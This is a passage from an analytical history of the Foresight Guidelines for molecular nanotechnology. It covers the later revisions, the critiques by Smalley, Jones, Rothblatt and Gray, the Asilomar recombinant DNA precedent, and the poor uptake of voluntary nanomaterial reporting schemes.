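His complaint about scientists and officials, which these surveys do not address, is more plausible. Researchers seeking money for new coatings or electronics had an obvious reason to avoid a theory that people associated with the end of the world. At one hearing, the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, though his article had "energize[d] a debate".

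### The scorecards of version 4

In 2004, Jacobstein rewrote the *Foresight Guidelines* as three scorecards for version 4. Nanotechnology professionals and industry organisations would each rate themselves on eight statements, and governments on eleven, from 0 for no compliance to 5 for high compliance. Jacobstein took the idea from quality-control programmes, in which self-assessment was becoming standard. He wrote that precise scoring was not necessary at first, since the aim was to move developers from loose recommendations towards checking their own conduct.

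The main new rule came from Phoenix and Drexler: "Molecular manufacturing system designs make no use of self-replicating machines." The 2000 text had allowed factories to use replicators that could not multiply in nature. Under Version 4, developers were to avoid all replicators "except in approved and controlled circumstances", though it did not specify who would give approval.

Jacobstein kept most of the earlier safeguards for any replicators developers did build, and strengthened some of them. The 2000 version had only discouraged evolution, but version 4 called for replicators to be "incapable of evolutionary change". The government scorecard made openness to outside inspection a condition of using advanced forms of the technology. The earlier limits on who could have development tools now applied to replicating machines, while access to special-purpose systems that could not replicate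 would normally be unrestricted.

The rule depends on version 4's unusual definition of a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. A nanofactory that builds a second nanofactory on orders from an outside computer does not count, even if the number of factories doubles every day. The definition keeps the rule from outlawing the machines that Phoenix and Drexler recommended, but it also exempts a free-floating device that copies itself under the direction of a radio signal, which most people would call a replicator.

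Version 4 also dealt briefly with weapons. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had attended the Monterey workshop, contributed his students' analysis of existing treaties, which suggested that weapons based on MNT might fall outside all of them. Jacobstein expected military uses to include cheap precision munitions and high-performance aircraft. He thought treaties might be appropriate for particular weapons, but the group still endorsed none.

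### Version 6 and the return of the replicator

Jacobstein presented version 5 at a Foresight conference in October 2005, then revised the text substantially for version 6, dated April 2006. He separated three subjects that people often confused. The first was nanomaterials, which were already on sale and whose particles might be harmful to breathe in or absorb through the skin. He expected industrial hygiene and extensions of existing regulations to deal with them. The second was productive nanosystems, his new term for programmable molecular manufacturing systems such as the nanofactory. He wrote that the main risks of these systems lay in what people chose to make with them, including tiny security devices and large quantities of cheap conventional weapons.

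Jacobstein's third subject was replicators, and he corrected the oddity in the definition. He now called a machine with its own instructions an "autonomous" replicator, which allowed for non-autonomous ones that depend on outside control. He still held that manufacturing needed no autonomous replicators. But he thought non-autonomous ones might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security, and might form part of an "immune system" against hostile machines. Version 4 had called for regulators to sponsor research on such defences. By 2006 Jacobstein thought the defences might have to be in place before an attack, and he expected the two sides to keep adapting to each other, as predators and prey do.

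This change weakens the argument that grey goo would take an enormous engineering effort. A machine that patrols the environment and can copy itself under supervision already has three of the Center's five capabilities (mobility, a shell and fabrication). It lacks only onboard blueprints and the ability to live on natural materials. A hostile engineer who got hold of one would have much less to add than someone starting with a nanofactory. Jacobstein thought responsible organisations could make these machines "arbitrarily safe" by adding layers of controls, but he conceded that a determined group might, with considerable difficulty, turn them into autonomous replicators.

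Jacobstein also gave government a larger role. He wrote that voters would probably want oversight by elected representatives, and that government agencies would have to do most of the monitoring of military uses. He thought regulation would eventually involve health and environmental agencies, the Defense Department and the CIA. His confidence in voluntary norms had also grown. Version 4 had said that "soft law" may in some instances be as effective as "hard law" at preventing unsafe practices, while version 6 called it "at least as effective". He cited no new evidence for the stronger claim.

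### Doubts about the whole design

Some scientists thought that nobody would ever build either the replicators or the factories. The best known was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering carbon-60. In 2001 he argued that a machine could not build things atom by atom because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted.

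The physicist Richard Jones had a different objection. He doubted that rigid miniature gears and conveyors were a sensible design, because at the scale of molecules heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces stick together. Living cells use soft, flexible molecules that exploit these conditions, and Jones expected workable nanomachines to resemble biology more than factory machinery.

If he is right, both Drexler's engineering and his argument for safety are in doubt. Phoenix and Drexler could set grey goo aside largely because their factories would be thoroughly non-biological, with no ability to forage or evolve. Machines closer to living cells might not share those advantages, so they would need the safeguards of the earlier Guidelines much more than a nanofactory would.

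### What Congress asked and what it was told

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* of December 2003 authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology at five agencies over four years. It also required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the national programme and carry out two special studies.

One study was to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. Congress listed six topics for it to cover: self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, and the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence. The first four match the Guidelines so closely that whoever wrote the clause had probably read them.

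The National Research Council committee largely did not address those four items. Its 2006 chapter on responsible development is about nanomaterials, including experiments in which carbon nanotubes had toxic effects in the lungs of mice and rats. The committee concluded that nobody could yet assess the risks of such materials rigorously. It recommended more safety research and called sound guidelines and standards "imperative", but it did not discuss self-replicating machines, which left Congress without an answer about them. The emphasis on nanomaterials was reasonable because workers were already handling nanotubes.

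The other study examined the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Foresight Institute's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Deveopment Act* relayed a complaint from the website Nanotechnology Now that this wording left out molecular manufacturing. The committee chose to consider the broader question anyway.

It found self-assembly feasible for making materials and simple devices, but limited by errors. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being misplaced, a device with ten million parts will come out perfect less than once in 20,000 attempts. Building complex things therefore requires a way to guide the parts or correct mistakes, which Drexler's machinery is supposed to provide.

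The National Research Council committee sided with neither Drexler nor Smalley on that machinery. It said that to make large products, the machines would have to combine a very low error rate with very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency. Drexler had given technical arguments that they could, but researchers had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. The closest experiments used a scanning probe, an instrument with an atomically sharp tip, to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. Australian researchers had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a crystal. The work was slow, very difficult and far from factory production.

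The committee praised Drexler's work by comparing it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which appeared 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute called the report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

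Twenty years later, MNT is still a proposal. Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, so nobody has tested any version of the Guidelines on the machines it was written for.

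## Whether developers could be trusted to govern themselves

Developers are usually the first to learn of a hazard, as Drexler was with runaway replicators. In the early 1970s biologists warned of dangers in their own work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Paul Berg had begun research with tumour viruses and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared that the experiment might produce an infectious cancer. No rule prohibited it, but Berg agreed to postpone it.

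In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) defends the Guidelines by pointing to the biotechnology rules, which he calls the most successful example of technology control in the last century. He attributes their success mainly to professional culture. He argues that colleagues notice misconduct an official would miss, that people who think a rule is morally binding will follow it even where the law cannot reach them, and that newcomers learn this habit from the people they work with. Reynolds took part in the Monterey workshop, so in defending the Guidelines he was partly defending his own work.

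Reynolds also argues that heavier regulation would backfire. A ban on assemblers alone would leave almost all the preparatory research legal and push only the last stage underground. A ban broad enough to cover the preparatory work would also cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for in either case, because the main tools are computers and scanning microscopes, which laboratories often build themselves. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that very strict rules often go unenforced. For example, the US workplace safety agency had to meet such demanding standards that it had regulated only ten of the many toxic substances in workplaces.

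Confining the research to military laboratories would also have absurd consequences. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Reynolds retells the story of a scientist who had left the atomic programme and in 1953 asked the government for a safe to protect weapons calculations he had done on his own. He no longer had a security clearance, so it was illegal for him to possess his own calculations.

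These are good arguments against bans and secrecy, but they do not show that developers will keep their promises. Reynolds himself says that professional ethics are "not sufficient", that deliberate abuse is a bigger problem than accidents, and that government should coordinate and monitor. He reads the Guidelines as advice to future regulators. He also values them as protection against panic in Congress, which passed an internet decency law in the 1990s after a magazine cover story based on a study that critics later discredited.

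### The recombinant DNA precedent

Jacobstein's 2006 text discusses the recombinant DNA rules under the heading "Successful Precedent". Scientists called for a moratorium on the riskiest experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume them. They recommended the strictest precautions for the experiments they thought most hazardous. Some precautions were physical, such as specially equipped laboratories, and others were biological, such as using delicate bacteria that could survive only in a laboratory. Making a replicator depend on an artificial vitamin applies the same idea. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into official rules.

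From then on, compliance was mandatory for most academic biologists. The rules bound researchers funded by the NIH, which could suspend or end their grants. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such research, so a university could risk losing its grants over a project that someone else had funded.

The private companies that submitted their work for review were formally free to ignore the rules, and their conduct is the episode's best evidence for self-regulation. But they had reasons besides conscience to comply. According to Reynolds, standard licensing agreements called for compliance, so a company might have promised it by contract in order to use someone else's invention. Harsher rules were also a real possibility. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, an article from the time, describes many cities and towns joining the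 debate, so that scientists and the NIH no longer controlled it. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about "Frankenstein-type microbes coming out of the sewers".

Gene therapy later exposed a weakness in the system. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used a modified adenovirus to carry a gene into his liver. The NIH rules already required researchers to report serious adverse events immediately, and grants depended on compliance. When the agency asked for the records of other adenovirus trials, it learned of 691 such events, of which researchers had reported only 39 (under 6 per cent) as required.

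Researchers gain prestige and perhaps a licence by submitting a plan for review, but reporting that a patient has fallen ill brings them trouble. The precedent therefore supports a code backed by a funding agency much better than a purely voluntary one, and even then someone has to check the reports. Von Ehr's proposal would have given the Guidelines this backing by having grant-making agencies require a pledge to follow them. Jacobstein's account of the Guidelines' first seven years mentions no agency that adopted the proposal.

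Recombinant DNA's good safety record may also be very weak evidence that the Asilomar rules worked. Lewis (2025), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, an article adapted from a 2009 talk, notes that nobody had documented any harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years since Asilomar. Lewis concludes that the scientists who had thought the risk insignificant were right. If so, there would have been few disasters even without the rules. The rules did achieve something by letting research resume and reassuring Congress, but a dangerous replicator would test a code of conduct in a way that recombinant DNA never did.

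Lewis also doubted that the situations were comparable. In 1975 the technology existed and laboratories were waiting to use it, whereas nobody working towards molecular manufacturing was waiting for rules about escaped replicators. He thought nanomaterials, which companies were already selling, were a closer parallel.

Historians and lawyers still disagree about whether scientists can regulate themselves. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) conclude from the history of the first NIH rules that self-regulation is feasible, though they acknowledge that recent events, including safety incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, seem to show otherwise.

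### Rothblatt's criticism and her alternative

In a July 2005 talk, Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and the chairman of a biotechnology company, asked whether the Guidelines would hold up like a walnut shell or crack like an eggshell on contact with real technology. She complained that the scorecards gave developers "no guidance in terms of what to do with your score".

The quality-control programmes that inspired the scorecards offer only limited reassurance about self-regulation. Customers will soon complain about defective products if a manufacturer ignores a bad quality score, but a developer who ignores a bad safety score may hear nothing until there is an accident. Jacobstein used Rothblatt's comments, among others, in preparing version 5, but version 6 kept the same scale of 0 to 5.

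In *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006), Rothblatt also points to a conflict between the Guidelines' call for rules tailored to each level of risk and their call for as little regulation as possible. Rothblatt, a lawyer, writes that in her experience rules get longer as their writers try to specify more, and that the US Code of Federal Regulations is enormous because its writers try to cover every possibility.

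This is true of some provisions. Defining a "responsible" developer in a way that a court could apply would take many pages. This is less true of the central prohibition, because a rule can be short and exact when the hazard is narrow. Forrest's limit of 20 generations takes one sentence to state, and an inspector could check it.

She also found it odd that nearly half of the guidelines dealt with self-replication when their authors considered it unnecessary and unlikely. Lewis agreed, and thought the emphasis distracted from larger problems such as weapons and lost livelihoods. On the narrower point, the authors could fairly reply that the attention a danger deserves depends on how much harm it could do as well as how likely it is.

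Rothblatt proposed replacing self-regulation with a treaty organisation called IntelRep, which would hold the exclusive worldwide right to produce self-replicators. She modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that sold satellite communications to its members. Every country would receive a small share and could buy more. IntelRep would run competing laboratories in Asia, the Americas and a combined Europe and Africa, and would fund itself by selling products to its members. In return, members would let it monitor nanotechnology companies on their territory and would prosecute anyone who broke its monopoly. She imagined that the monopoly might be worth $100 billion and that a share offering could finance the whole scheme.

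Her plan rests on the principles that people exposed to a risk should consent to it, directly or through representatives, and that those worst off should benefit most. It therefore answers a question that the Guidelines barely address. The Guidelines also forbid releasing replicators into the open, whereas under her plan IntelRep could do so to deal with disasters if representatives of the affected people agreed. Kurzweil liked the proposal. He expected a defensive immune system would eventually have to replicate to reach every place in time, and he wanted a wise organisation in charge of it.

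IntelRep would be a developer that also inspects other developers, so it would largely regulate itself. Rothblatt counted it as an advantage that the profit motive would encourage its managers to take risks, but that is a poor incentive for the only body allowed to make replicators. Members might be slow to shut down a laboratory that was paying them dividends. A treaty also does nothing about people who ignore it, an objection Foresight had already made to Joy.

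### Self-interest and the missing public

Gray (2022), in *Governing nanotechnology*, is more suspicious of scientists' motives. He argues that many codes since Asilomar have served more to prevent limits on scientists' privileges than to protect the public. His evidence includes the historian Charles Weiner's recollection of a talk the geneticist David Baltimore gave at MIT in 1974. According to Weiner, Baltimore said the planned Asilomar meeting was about "avoiding governmental responses", which he feared would be too rigid and too hard to reverse. Weiner admired the effort but wondered how scientists could exclude the public from a matter of public concern.

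Gray is writing about later codes, especially the Responsible NanoCode, whose working group he says corporations dominated, and he does not mention the Foresight Guidelines. His charge still partly fits them. In the 2006 text, Jacobstein urges developers to adopt their own controls "rather than have external controls imposed upon" them, and adds that the extent of further controls will depend partly on how well the voluntary ones work.

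The authors can answer that they also wanted the Guidelines to lead to enforceable law, which people trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want. A self-interested motive also does not make a rule bad. The biologists at Asilomar accepted strict limits on their experiments in order to avoid legislation. Gray's point is a reason to examine what a code makes its authors give up. The Guidelines of 2000 asked developers to give up free-living replicators, which few of them wanted to build.

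The stronger objection is about consent, because an escaped replicator could harm people who had never heard of the technology. Jacobstein names twelve participants in the Monterey workshop, and Reynolds says the group included people from scientific, defence, environmental and legal circles. The group was broader than a meeting of engineers, but nobody outside it had chosen any of its members to represent them.

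Lewis defends the same exclusion in the case of Asilomar, where scientists discussed only the immediate question of safety and left out biological warfare, patents and the ethics of altering human genes. He thinks a wider meeting would never have settled the safety question, and biotechnology might have been "stillborn". But he wonders whether a parallel discussion with a wider community would have prevented some of the later controversy.

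Foresight could not claim the same urgency, since no experiments were on hold. It published the draft and asked for comments, which is more than many professional bodies do, but commenting on a finished draft gives people less influence than helping to decide what it should cover. In 2006 Jacobstein accepted that voters would probably want some oversight, and he connected this with the difference between risks people take voluntarily and risks that spread to others.

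Leaving the public out can hurt developers as well. Reynolds cites research suggesting that the success of self-regulation in biotechnology was one reason Americans hardly discussed genetically modified crops until the late 1990s, when the crops were already being grown. Opponents then took the lead in the debate. The Human Genome Project handled the problem better by funding research into its ethical and social effects from the start. Gray says this research received 3 per cent of the project's funding, while Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnology researcher whom Reynolds quotes, says it received 5 per cent.

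### Who adopted the Guidelines

One of the workshop's goals was to get organisations that sponsored nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the Guidelines. Zyvex became the first corporate supporter in June 2000, but two of the drafters worked there, so its support is weak evidence that the Guidelines appealed to outsiders. Jacobstein admitted in 2006 that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult". His history of the document lists workshops, reviewers and presentations, but no other companies that had adopted it.

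The Guidelines had more success in Washington. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Peterson and Kurzweil testified before the House science committee in April 2003 and then advised on the wording of amendments to the nanotechnology bill. The Guidelines were a source for the clause on self-replicating machines, but the National Research Council later left that clause largely unanswered.

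Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012), in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, assess the Guidelines more favorably. They say the Guidelines had little direct regulatory effect because the technology did not exist, but were highly effective in raising issues and helped build a strong ethical consensus against autonomous replicators. As an example, they cite a 2004 General Dynamics study of self-replicating machines for NASA, in which the designers took care to keep their proposals consistent with the Guidelines.

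The NASA study is the best evidence that anyone outside the drafting group followed the rules in technical work, though it produced only designs on paper. The wider consensus against autonomous replicators is harder to credit to Foresight, because engineers had a separate reason to avoid them once Drexler and Phoenix had argued that factories would do the job better. That consensus may not be universal. Gray writes that advances such as those in DNA research are encouraging work on autonomous reproducing nanosystems, but his source is a 2017 *HuffPost* article, which is thin evidence.

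### Voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

Governments tried voluntary schemes with nanotechnology companies that had real products. In 2006 the UK environment department, Defra, began a two-year programme that asked companies to submit whatever data they had on their nanomaterials, including hazards and exposure. Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007) reports that Defra had received nine submissions after a year, two of them from universities. The government estimated that 372 organisations in the UK worked in micro- and nanomanufacturing. These figures imply a participation rate of 2.4 per cent. The true rate was higher, since some of these organisations presumably made nothing that the scheme covered, but it was still very low.

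The US Environmental Protection Agency ran a similar programme from January 2008 to December 2009, with these results, according to Abbott and colleagues:

| What the agency asked for | Response |
|---|---|
| Existing data | 31 companies, covering 132 nanomaterials |
| New data from in-depth testing | 4 companies |
| Coverage of materials likely to be on the US market | About 10 per cent |

Many of the reports contained no data on hazards or exposure, and many companies claimed confidentiality for part of what they submitted. The agency learned a good deal from the data but concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily, and it turned to more traditional ways of collecting information. Companies seem to have decided that taking part would bring few benefits and might draw attention from regulators, activists and journalists. Some were unsure whether their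 products counted as nanotechnology, and others preferred not to use the word.

According to Nanowerk, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied 20 years of voluntary environmental programmes in the United States. They found that the successful ones combined benefits, such as good publicity and technical help, with the threat of regulation if companies did not cooperate. They recommended making any voluntary scheme for nanomaterials compulsory within three years. The recombinant DNA rules had come with both benefits and a threat of regulation. The Guidelines proposed some benefits, but in 2000 no regulator was ready to act if developers did not comply.

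The nanomaterial schemes are only a rough guide to how developers would treat the Guidelines. Joining them meant spending money and disclosing possible faults in products that companies were already selling. If Drexler and Phoenix are right, the Guidelines' central prohibition would cost honest companies almost nothing, so low participation in the reporting schemes is weak evidence that these companies would break it.

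The record of the reporting schemes is much stronger evidence about the provisions that cost companies something, such as keeping audit trails, admitting inspectors and refusing to sell to a customer who has not signed up. As with the reporting schemes, the company bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to other people. None of the eleven voluntary or non-binding schemes that Abbott and colleagues reviewed, which included the Foresight Guidelines, did significant monitoring or gave companies a strong incentive to comply. Signing up to such provisions before anyone can build a nanofactory costs a company nothing, so even a long list of signatures in 2006 would not have shown what the same companies would do once they had nanofactories to sell.
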